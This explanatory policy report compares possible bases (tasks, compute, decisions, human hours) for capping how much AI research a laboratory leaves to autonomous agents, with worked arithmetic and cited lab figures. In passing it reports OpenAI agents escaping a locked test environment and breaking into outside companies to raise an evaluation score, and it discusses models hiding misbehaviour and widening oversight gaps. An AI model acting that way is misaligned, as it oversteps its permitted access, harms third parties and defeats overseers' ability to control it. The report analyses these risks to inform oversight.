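# Units for a cap on autonomous AI research: tasks, compute, decisions and human hours

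## Caps on autonomous AI research and why the unit matters

A cap on autonomous AI research limits how much of the work of developing new AI systems a laboratory may leave to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a job scheduler (which assigns computing jobs to a laboratory's chips). Agents already do a good part of this work at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and several of these companies aim to automate all of it. This practice is called AI research automation, or "AI R&D automation" in much of the literature.

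Any such cap needs a unit. A rule that agents may do at most 30 percent of a laboratory's research cannot be applied until someone specifies how research is counted, such as by tasks, computing power, important decisions or working hours. A laboratory may be well under the limit on one of these counts and far over it on another. A cap's *basis* is the quantity in which it counts research work. A *share cap* limits autonomous work as a fraction of all research work, with both measured on the same basis.

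### How laboratories develop a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure reinforces whatever scored well. Because a large training run is expensive and takes months to plan, laboratories test most changes at small scale first.

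*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. They run the experiments, often across many machines at once, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas. Changes that hold up go into a large training run. Staff then test what the trained model can do and whether it behaves dangerously, before the company decides whether to release it.

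Agents have taken on some of these stages more than others. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with staff of frontier companies and outside experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on that workshop, separates the tasks of research scientists (forming hypotheses, choosing among ideas, allocating chips) from those of research engineers (writing code, fixing bugs, keeping experiments running). It reports that most of AI's value at the time was in engineering. One participant had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built himself.

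AI systems have since taken on more of the engineering. Several laboratories now report that AI systems generate most of their new code, according to Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* adds that agents repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and that in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to follow up. Sarma and colleagues know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

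It is hard to say how long that will remain true. The Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The comparison covers only one problem and two people, so it is weak evidence about research judgement in general, but it suggests that the scientist's tasks are not permanently beyond AI models.

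Autonomous AI research uses two kinds of computing power. *Experiment compute* is the chip time a laboratory uses for training runs and research experiments. *Inference compute* is the chip time it uses to run models it has already trained, which here means the agents that do research inside the laboratory. When an agent writes a script and starts a training job, the writing uses inference compute and the job uses experiment compute. The two amounts can differ enormously. An agent may need only a few minutes of inference to launch a job that occupies thousands of chips for a week, or it may read code for days without launching anything.

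### The two harms

The first harm is that AI progress could outpace safety work and institutions. If agents speed up research, and the resulting models speed it up again, new capabilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or built defences. The Institute for Progress cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release marked a large jump in AI's cybersecurity capabilities, and considers a future in which jumps of that size come every week or every day. Safety research might not keep up even if agents work on it too. Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly when a model may hide its misbehaviour, and that this could make safety research harder to speed up.

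The second harm is that people lose sight or control of how successor systems are made. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more code and experiments to check, while a laboratory that relies on agents may employ fewer people to check them. Those who remain may also lose the detailed knowledge of the codebase needed to spot errors. In the worst case, a model with unwanted goals would shape the training of the next one.

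The evidence for both harms is incomplete. The Institute for Progress contrasts Anthropic's own benchmarking, which shows a steeper trend beginning with the Mythos models, with independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI, which had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works. Automation could help oversight as well as harm it, because agents leave extensive logs and a laboratory can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues therefore treat whether automation strengthens or weakens oversight as an open question.

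Either harm can also occur without the other. A laboratory whose research moves slowly, but whose staff no longer read what their agents change in the training code, has an oversight problem and no speed problem. If people examine every important step of a very fast programme, the laboratory has only a speed problem. A basis that tracks one harm well may therefore barely track the other.

### Who has asked for limits

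The most prominent request came from employees of frontier AI companies, who published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, when Willison (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed, reprinted the statement, which says that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace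 the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter asks for the means to slow down automated research. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and it does not specify a quantity to limit.

The request had become more pressing a week earlier, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they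 urged the laboratories to coordinate among themselves and said that this was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

The most developed version of the idea is in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an Institute for Progress report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026). They consider "pacing" too vague to guide policy and propose a conditional meaning for it. Government and industry would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a laboratory passed a threshold, incentives would shift its chips and staff towards spreading existing AI capabilities through the economy or towards research that makes further automation safer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would draft guidelines on the thresholds, the level of human oversight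 that automated research requires, and the division of resources between capability research and safety work.

Fist and colleagues do not claim that today's level of automation justifies any of these steps, and they expect that even a paced laboratory might improve its models much faster than laboratories do now. They also leave open what the thresholds should measure, mentioning the speed of research and the kind of capability it aims at as possibilities. Thresholds could also measure the share of work done autonomously, which would require choosing a basis for calculating that share.

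None of the laws, bills and company policies that Fist and colleagues and Chan and colleagues describe contains a share cap:

- **State laws.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige large developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models in internal use. Neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research.
- **Federal bills.** The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from the internal use of models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research.
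- **Company policies.** Anthropic's threshold is a matter of speed: two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate, compressed into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is a matter of capability, namely a model as useful as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every one of its researchers. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

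This leaves open whether a draft treaty or a less prominent policy has one. In 2024, a group of scientists proposed a red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval, but it bans a type of act and sets no share. The closest thing to a share cap may be an option that Chan and colleagues mention in passing, which is to mandate minimum levels of human involvement in AI research. A rule that people must do at least 70 percent of the work caps everything else at 30 percent, so it also needs a basis for measuring those shares.

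### Four bases and three tests

A cap can use any of four bases. The *task* basis counts pieces of research work and how many of them agents completed on their own. The *compute* basis measures chip time and how much of it went to agents or to experiments that agents directed. The *decision* basis counts consequential decisions and how many of them agents made. Consequential decisions are choices that materially change what a laboratory trains, how it tests the result or where it deploys it. The *human-hour* basis measures the time a skilled person would have needed to do what the agents did.

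The four units can give very different measures of the same work. Suppose a researcher asks an agent on a Friday evening to find a better setting for one part of the training procedure. Over the weekend the agent writes the code, runs forty small training experiments, compares them and enters the best setting into the plan for the next large run. This could count as one task or forty, depending on how a task is defined. The compute used is forty small runs plus a little inference, a trivial amount next to the large run that will use the result. The work counts as one decision if the setting matters enough to be consequential. In human hours, it may equal two weeks of an engineer's time.

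Three tests help in choosing a basis for the cap. A basis is **measurable** if two honest auditors working from the same records would reach about the same figure. Honest auditors could easily disagree, because laboratories organise their research differently. Chan and colleagues caution that companies could define task categories, or sort their uses of compute, in ways that make the results impossible to compare.

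A basis is **gameable** if its reading can fall while the work stays the same. If a rule exempts any result that a person has approved, for example, a laboratory could have someone click "approve" on each result without reading it. Its measured autonomous share would drop to zero with no change in who does the research. Companies might well have a motive to do this, since Chan and colleagues expect that some could understate their automation for fear of government intervention. Unlike lying, gaming can leave every figure accurate under the rule as written, so an audit that only checks the figures would not catch it.

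A basis is **risk-relevant** if its reading rises when one of the two harms becomes likelier. This can conflict with the first test. The share of research spending that goes to computing is one of the easiest figures to obtain, because accountants can largely calculate it from existing records. But that share also rises when chips become more expensive or a company pays for a larger training run, and neither means that agents have taken over any work. The opposite failure is more worrying. Chan and colleagues describe a laboratory that has automated nearly everything except one activity, such as setting the overall research direction, which holds back the rest. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically but barely move the figures.

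No basis for a cap currently has the data it would require. Sarma and colleagues find that nobody, including the frontier laboratories and leading hardware vendors, systematically reports the share of research that is automated, the compute allocated to AI-directed experiments, or how much model improvement comes from ideas that AI systems generated. A share cap would limit the first of these, but a regulator who imposed one at 30 percent today could not tell from regular public reporting which laboratories were already above it.

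Part of the problem is disclosure. Chan and colleagues note that laboratories probably track their chip use meticulously to manage costs and plan capacity, but competitors could learn a good deal about a laboratory's resources from the figures. The Institute for Progress wants companies to voluntarily publish, among other things, the ratio of compute spent on AI-designed experiments to compute spent on human-designed ones, and how often people review or intervene in each type of task. It advises against legally requiring this information. Voluntary reporting may be enough for following trends, but it would be a weak basis for an enforceable limit. Decisions pose a more basic difficulty, because companies would have to settle which ones count as high-stakes before they could record an agent's part in them.

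## Autonomous work and the arithmetic of a share

The *numerator* of a share cap is the autonomous work in a given period, and the *denominator* is all research work in that period. Calculating the fraction requires deciding how little human involvement makes a piece of work autonomous. Figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 show that this decision can change the result enormously.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

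Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. The first of these measurements is the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that tracks how far Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has taken over the company's research and development.

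The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations, and Epoch AI wanted a similar but much more detailed database for AI research. The first version lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic calls these ratings AL0 to AL5. The last column of the table gives the share of Anthropic's work that had reached each level or higher.

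| Level | What AI does | What people do | Anthropic's work at this level or above, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything | 100% |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before, in the same way | over 90% |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it | over 90% |
| AL3, collaborates | Large parts of the task | Direct closely, make the choices and join the parts together | over 90% |
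| AL4, leads | Most of the task, starting from a general request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | 0% |

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic compiled a sample of about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged the tasks under 542 headings, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then researched how the company carries out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

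Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In August it had at least a collaborative role in over 90 percent of the work and was fully autonomous in none. Anthropic's autonomous share for August is therefore over 90 percent if autonomy begins at AL3, 26 percent if it begins at AL4, and zero if it begins at AL5.

If a 30 percent cap had applied that month with the line at AL3, Anthropic would have had to hand most of its research back to people. With the line at AL4, it would have been four percentage points under the cap, but the share had risen by about 25 points in six months and at that pace would have passed 30 percent within about a month. With the line at AL5, the cap would have had no effect, even though about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's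 *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Even the zero depends on how the top level is defined. Epoch AI's top level allows "little or no human involvement". In Mint's account of Anthropic's index, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault in the training code and the fix goes into use without anyone looking at it, the work might qualify as AL5 under Epoch AI's wording. It would not qualify under Mint's stricter description, because a person identified the problem.

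A cap could instead draw its line between AL4 and AL5. *Autonomous work* would then be work in which a person may set the task and look at the outcome but does not intervene in between. Only some of the work that Claude "leads" would meet this definition, because a supervisor at AL4 may have had to step in.

This line is easier to check than "close direction", which is a matter of judgement, because agent logs can show whether anyone stepped in. OpenAI already publishes figures of this type. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), they include how often agents succeed and how often people have to intervene, by estimated task length. But people may leave an agent alone because the work is going well or because they aren't paying attention, and the log looks the same in both cases. Bodkin and colleagues add that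 an intervention does not prove understanding either, since someone can send an agent back to try again after seeing only that its output failed.

They make a similar point about the index itself. At AL4 a person has to supervise and approve, but the definition does not require that person to understand what the agent did. Empty approvals could therefore keep a laboratory's AL5 share at zero. (Whether a person's approval makes a *decision* human is a problem of its own.)

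### How far the index can be trusted

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". The border between AL3 and AL4 ("leads") is particularly important because at least 64 percent of Anthropic's work was at AL3 in August. A good part of that work could move to AL4 if raters were slightly more generous about what counts as a general request, or if researchers changed their working habits slightly, for example by checking on their agents twice a day instead of every hour.

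Using Claude as the rater makes the result harder to check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that companies have no standard method. The rater may set the level too high if a researcher steers an agent's project in office conversations, because the written records may show only the agent's part. If a manager routinely replies "looks good" on Slack, the rater may mistake this for supervision and set the level too low.

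Such errors matter less for following a trend than for enforcing a limit. A rater that is always somewhat too generous can still detect a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Under a 30 percent cap, however, a bias of five points could decide whether a laboratory is found to break the rule, and the laboratory would have a reason to prefer a rater that gives low scores. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value of its metrics at which limits would begin. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing the frontier.

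Outside auditors could reduce the problem. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor such figures. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, suggests what the public might learn from such access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

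According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of zero for AL5. It does not show whether the 26 percent figure for AL4 is right, which METR did not need to check to answer its question about speed.

### What a share cap allows

Once the line is in place, the rest is algebra. Let A be the amount of autonomous work in a month and H the amount of work people do, both in the same unit. The autonomous share is A/(A + H), and a cap of c requires that

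A/(A + H) ≤ c.

Multiplying both sides by A + H gives A ≤ cA + cH. Moving the terms with A to one side gives A(1 − c) ≤ cH, and therefore

A ≤ H × c/(1 − c).

This is the most autonomous work the laboratory may do. Adding H to both sides gives the most work it may do in total:

A + H ≤ H/(1 − c).

| Cap on the autonomous share | Most autonomous work allowed | Most total work allowed |
|---|---|---|
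| 10% | 0.11 H | 1.11 H |
| 30% | 0.43 H | 1.43 H |
| 50% | 1 H | 2 H |
| 80% | 4 H | 5 H |
| 90% | 9 H | 10 H |
| 95% | 19 H | 20 H |

Under a 50 percent cap, a laboratory can do twice as much work as its people do. At 80 percent it can do five times as much, and at 90 percent ten times. Progress may not increase by the same multiples, because agents may take the easier tasks or spend their time waiting for the same chips.

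As the cap rises, the allowance grows slowly at first and then very fast. Raising the cap from 10 to 20 percent lets total work grow by an eighth, but raising it from 80 to 90 percent lets total work double, as does raising it from 90 to 95. A five-point concession in a negotiation therefore gives away much more when the cap is already high.

Measurement errors grow in the same way. Suppose auditors can determine the share only to within two percentage points. At a cap of 30 percent, the true limit on total work is then between 1.39 and 1.47 times H, which hardly matters. At a cap of 90 percent, it is between 8.3 and 12.5 times H. A high cap therefore needs much more precise measurement than a low one, and an index that depends on subjective ratings is unlikely to be that precise.

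The formula also requires every piece of work to be either autonomous or human, and much real work is a mixture. Take 100 units of work divided roughly as Anthropic's was in August: agents lead 26, people and agents collaborate on 64, and people do the other 10 with little or no help. Treating points on the index as units of work is a simplification, but it shows what happens to the mixed part under a 30 percent cap:

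- **Collaborative work counts as human.** H is 74, and the cap allows about 32 units of autonomous work. The laboratory has 26 and complies.
- **Collaborative work counts as autonomous.** H is only 10, and the cap allows about 4 units. The laboratory has 90.
- **Collaborative work does not count at all.** The laboratory has 26 autonomous units and 10 human ones, a share of 72 percent. The cap again allows about 4 units.

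Reclassifying a unit of collaborative work from human to autonomous increases the autonomous total and also reduces the human work on which the allowance depends. Counting part of each collaborative unit as autonomous, such as half, would avoid treating the work as entirely one or the other, but the choice of fraction would need to be justified.

### Hiring, layoffs and faster people

A share cap limits autonomous work only in proportion to human work, so a company that can keep hiring can keep increasing both. Under a cap of c, each additional unit of human work permits c/(1 − c) additional units of autonomous work, or four units if the cap is 80 percent. If a laboratory's staff work 16,000 hours a month, an 80 percent cap measured in human hours permits agents to do the equivalent of 64,000 human hours. If the laboratory doubles its staff, agents may do the equivalent of 128,000 hours,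 and the share is still 80 percent.

Whether this is a flaw depends on which harm the cap is meant to prevent. A fixed ratio makes some sense if the worry is that people will lose track of what agents do, since it limits the amount of agent work per hour of human work, but it helps only if people spend enough of those hours overseeing agents. A share cap does not directly address the worry that AI progress will become too fast for institutions, because a large laboratory may do far more autonomous research than a small one at the same share.

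Human work can also increase without any hiring. Suppose AI assistance lets each researcher finish twice as many tasks in the same hours while still directing the work closely, and the rule counts those tasks as human. If the cap is measured in tasks, H doubles and so does the amount of autonomous work allowed, but if it is measured in hours worked, neither changes.

The cap also depends on whether verification counts as research work. Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI does more of the research, people may shift towards verifying that agents have designed and run experiments correctly. If verification counts, a laboratory that assigns more people to check its agents is allowed to run more agents, which is a sensible incentive as long as the checking is real. If it does not count, H shrinks as people move from doing research to supervising it, and the cap tightens as the laboratory gives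 more attention to oversight.

Layoffs have the opposite effect to hiring. A laboratory at a 90 percent cap that loses a tenth of its human work must also cut its agents' work by a tenth, which is nine times the human work it lost. This gives the laboratory a strong reason to keep its researchers, and also a reason to pad the denominator, for example by employing people to do routine work that nobody needs.

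### Absolute caps and frozen denominators

An absolute cap limits the amount of autonomous work, A, to a fixed number, K. K can be set so that the cap initially allows the same amount of autonomous work as a share cap, with the two diverging as staffing changes. The table compares a 50 percent share cap with an absolute cap of 16,000 hours' worth of autonomous work a month.

| Human work in the month | Allowed under the 50% share cap | Allowed under the absolute cap | Autonomous share at the absolute limit |
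|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 hours | 16,000 hours | 16,000 hours | 50% |
| 32,000 hours, after hiring | 32,000 hours | 16,000 hours | 33% |
| 8,000 hours, after layoffs | 8,000 hours | 16,000 hours | 67% |

The absolute cap stays the same when the company hires, so it is better for limiting how much autonomous research takes place. It gives no protection when the company dismisses people, because the agents may do as much work as before with fewer people to watch them. An auditor needs to measure only A, so the company gains nothing by overstating its human work. However, a single K for every laboratory would restrict large ones severely and small ones hardly at all, and a company could claim the allowance twice by splitting in two. Splitting gains nothing under a share cap if both halves have to respect the same ratio.

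A regulator could also set the cap as a percentage of the research work done in a past year. If W is a laboratory's total research work in an average month of that year, the rule becomes A ≤ cW. Because W is fixed, this is an absolute cap with K = cW, except that each laboratory's limit depends on its own past work.

Freezing the base at W, the total work done in the base year, makes the same percentage cap much stricter. Suppose people did all the work in the base year and still do the same amount, so that H equals W. The ordinary share cap then allows Wc/(1 − c) of autonomous work, which is 1/(1 − c) times the Wc that the frozen cap allows. With 16,000 human hours and a cap of 80 percent, freezing lowers the limit from 64,000 hours' worth of agent work to 12,800. Total work under the frozen cap can reach at most (1 + c) times W, which is 1.8 times the base year at 80 percent and 1.9 times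 at 90 percent. The ordinary cap allows five times and ten times.

The resulting percentage is no longer a share of current work, and it can exceed 100. If a laboratory's agents did 20,000 hours' worth of work and the base was 16,000 hours, the laboratory would be at 125 percent. The figure is still meaningful because it compares the agents' output with that of the whole laboratory in the base year.

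But the choice of base year can be unfair. A laboratory that automated early receives a larger allowance because W includes its agents' past work. A new laboratory has no past work to measure, so it would need a base borrowed from elsewhere. If the government announced the base year in advance, companies could inflate their base by moving work into that year or classifying more of their activity as research.

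Updating the base annually would address some of these complaints, but it would also allow autonomous work to keep growing. Suppose human work stays at one unit and each year's autonomous work may reach 80 percent of the *previous* year's total. The total can then rise from 1 to 1.8 in the first year, 2.44 in the second and 2.95 in the third. It continues towards 5, the total that an ordinary 80 percent share cap would allow immediately. Annual updates therefore only delay the growth, and a regulator who wants a lasting ceiling has to keep the base fixed.

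### Work that did not exist before

Agents also change which work a laboratory does. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for this reason. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the company's study of its staff, gives some evidence of the effect. It reports that 27 percent of Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done, including small repairs, optional tools and exploratory projects that had not been worth doing before. The figure covers all assisted work, so it does not show how much *autonomous* work is new.

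Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks a month, of which people do 50 and agents do 50. Agents then take on 20 tasks that nobody would have done before, while people keep doing their 50. The agents' share of all tasks rises from 50 to 58 percent (70 out of 120). If the denominator is fixed at the original 100 tasks, the share rises to 70 percent. A regulator could also count only the original 100 tasks, in which case the agents' share stays at 50 percent.

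Of these, the frozen list best shows whether agents are replacing people, but it leaves out new work, such as the thousand training environments from the Georgetown workshop, which may be where the risk lies. More generally, Epoch AI recognises that future systems might advance AI by routes that do not resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would "completely miss the action". Old tasks may also disappear. For example, agents with other ways to communicate might never need to write the summary memos that researchers write for one another.

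For a cap on autonomous research, it is therefore safer to count all the work agents do, including the new work, and to decide separately whether the denominator should grow with it. A frozen list is more useful as a supplementary statistic, but its date still matters, because a list that Anthropic compiled from July 2026 records leaves out anything the company had stopped doing by then.

### One month at the example laboratory

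The example below compares the four bases on the same month of work at an invented laboratory. The laboratory employs 100 researchers, who each work 160 hours that month. They use agents throughout the day and leave many running overnight. The laboratory's records contain the following figures.

| Record | Amount in the month |
|---|---|
| **People** | |
| Researchers | 100 |
| Hours they worked | 16,000 |
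| **Tasks** | |
| Tasks closed | 10,000 |
| Of these, closed by agents alone | 7,000 |
| Time people would have needed for the agents' 7,000 tasks | 7,000 hours |
| **Agent running time** | |
| Hours that agents ran | 49,600 |
| **Compute** | |
| Research compute | 1,000,000 chip-hours |
| Of this, inference compute for running agents | 200,000 chip-hours |
| Of this, experiment compute | 800,000 chip-hours |
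| Experiment compute for runs that agents launched unasked | 120,000 chip-hours |
| **Decisions** | |
| Consequential decisions | 40 |
| Of these, made by agents alone | 2 |
| Of these, approved by a person within a minute on an agent's advice | 14 |

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. The 800,000 chip-hours for experiments include 120,000 for unasked runs. "Unasked" means no person had requested the experiment, so the 120,000 excludes runs an agent started on a researcher's instructions. The laboratory decides what counts as one task, and its tracking software counts each closed ticket as one.

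Three of the entries are in hours but measure different things. The 16,000 hours are the time people worked, including time spent directing and checking agents. The 7,000 hours are an estimate of how long skilled people would have taken to do the tasks that agents closed alone. The 49,600 hours are the combined running time of all agents, regardless of what they achieved, so ten agents running side by side for an hour add ten hours to the total.

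## Counts of tasks

A task count divides research into separate tasks and gives each the same weight. A task is classed as autonomous if an agent completed it alone, and as human if a person completed it, with or without help from AI.

Agents at the example laboratory closed 7,000 of the month's 10,000 tasks alone, or 70 percent. Under a 30 percent cap, if people still closed 3,000 tasks, agents could close about 1,286. The laboratory would have to cut the agents' tasks by more than four fifths.

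Laboratories' tracking software and agent logs already contain much of the data for such a count. But research tasks have no natural size, so the figure of 10,000 depends on where people happened to divide one task from the next.

### What counts as one task

The example laboratory counts tickets, which are entries in the software that a team uses to organise its work. Someone opens a ticket when a job comes up and closes it when the job is done. Tickets can cover any kind of work, and they carry names and dates that an auditor can check. But their size depends on each team's habits. One team may open a single ticket for a new set of safety tests, while another opens one for every test in the set.

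Much work also never gets a ticket. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports fewer posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Attendance has fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers apparently ask agents instead, which leaves logs. If a laboratory counted those logs as tasks, its autonomous share would rise partly because questions to colleagues often left no record and were never counted.

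A regulator could instead count merged changes, which are sets of edits that have gone into the company's shared code. A merged change is harder to invent than a ticket, but its size varies just as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. These fixes could count as over 800 tasks or as one. Counting merged changes also leaves out research that produces no code, such as watching a training run or deciding that a result is not worth following up.

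Agent sessions are another possible unit. A session runs from a person's instruction to the agent's last action, and the laboratory's systems log it automatically. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives an idea of how much the requests behind sessions vary in size. In a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 80.6 percent had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than half an hour, and 25.6 percent had made one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and the sample covered ordinary users who let OpenAI train on their queries. Agents also start other agents, so a session with fifteen helpers could count as one task or sixteen. The larger problem for a share cap is that people do not work in sessions, so there is no comparable count of human work for the denominator.

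One can also count types of work from a fixed list. "Monitoring training runs" would then be one item, however many runs there were that month.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

The best-known list of this kind comes from Epoch AI. Anthropic borrowed the list's 0-to-5 scale for its R&D Automation Index. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled the list from existing literature and brainstorming. They published it in a newsletter that Epoch AI reserves for its authors' own views, and they asked readers for corrections.

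O\*NET, the database they used as their model, is far too coarse for AI research. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier laboratory is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", an occupation with fifteen tasks. The first is, roughly, to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve computer hardware and software, which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

The new list has three layers. At the top are six phases of research:

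1. **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. **Build** code and datasets.
4. **Run** training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and the deployed models working.
5. **Analyse** experiments, models, deployments and outside work.
6. **Communicate** findings, feedback and decisions.

Each phase has several subcategories, which contain the individual tasks. The "Run" phase, for example, divides into monitoring runs, operating the hardware clusters and keeping deployed models reliable. Monitoring a run includes catching problems as they appear and returning the run to a healthy state.

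The three authors split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also made finer divisions where a task depends on research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will have such taste. They considered arranging the list by stage of training, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

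OpenAI's September report sorts the tokens that the company's coding agents produced between January and August 2026 into the categories on Epoch AI's list. (Tokens are the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes.) Activity rose in every category. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, but technical help and the monitoring of runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output.

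These data give a good picture of what agents use their tokens for, but they don't count tasks. A program may take thousands of tokens, while a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, so planning would account for a small share of tokens even if agents did a good deal of it. The data also contain no human work, so nobody can calculate from them what share of the work is autonomous.

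### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI also measures how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them, where "researchers" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff. In the method it described in September, an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier cannot establish, and its main chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A task could count as a success even if people stepped in, and they did so at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

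A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on November 18 with figures for success without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results vary widely by type of work. The next table combines OpenAI's headline figures with the rates for technical questions and for building environments, which come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

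| Type of task | Tasks agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs trained models) | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar spread. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

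The 46 percent is a success rate among the tasks that researchers gave to agents, whereas the autonomous share that a cap would limit is a fraction of all research tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 tasks of two to four hours and gives half of them to agents. If agents complete 46 percent of those alone, they have done 460 of the 2,000, a share of 23 percent. If researchers then delegated all 2,000 and the success rate stayed the same, the share would double even though the agents were no more capable.

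The success rate depends on which tasks people delegate. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so the rise since March does not measure capability alone. Based on the success rates for each type of task, the overall rate is 52 percent if half of the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are inference code. If monitoring grows to three quarters, the overall rate rises to about 66 percent with the same agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate.

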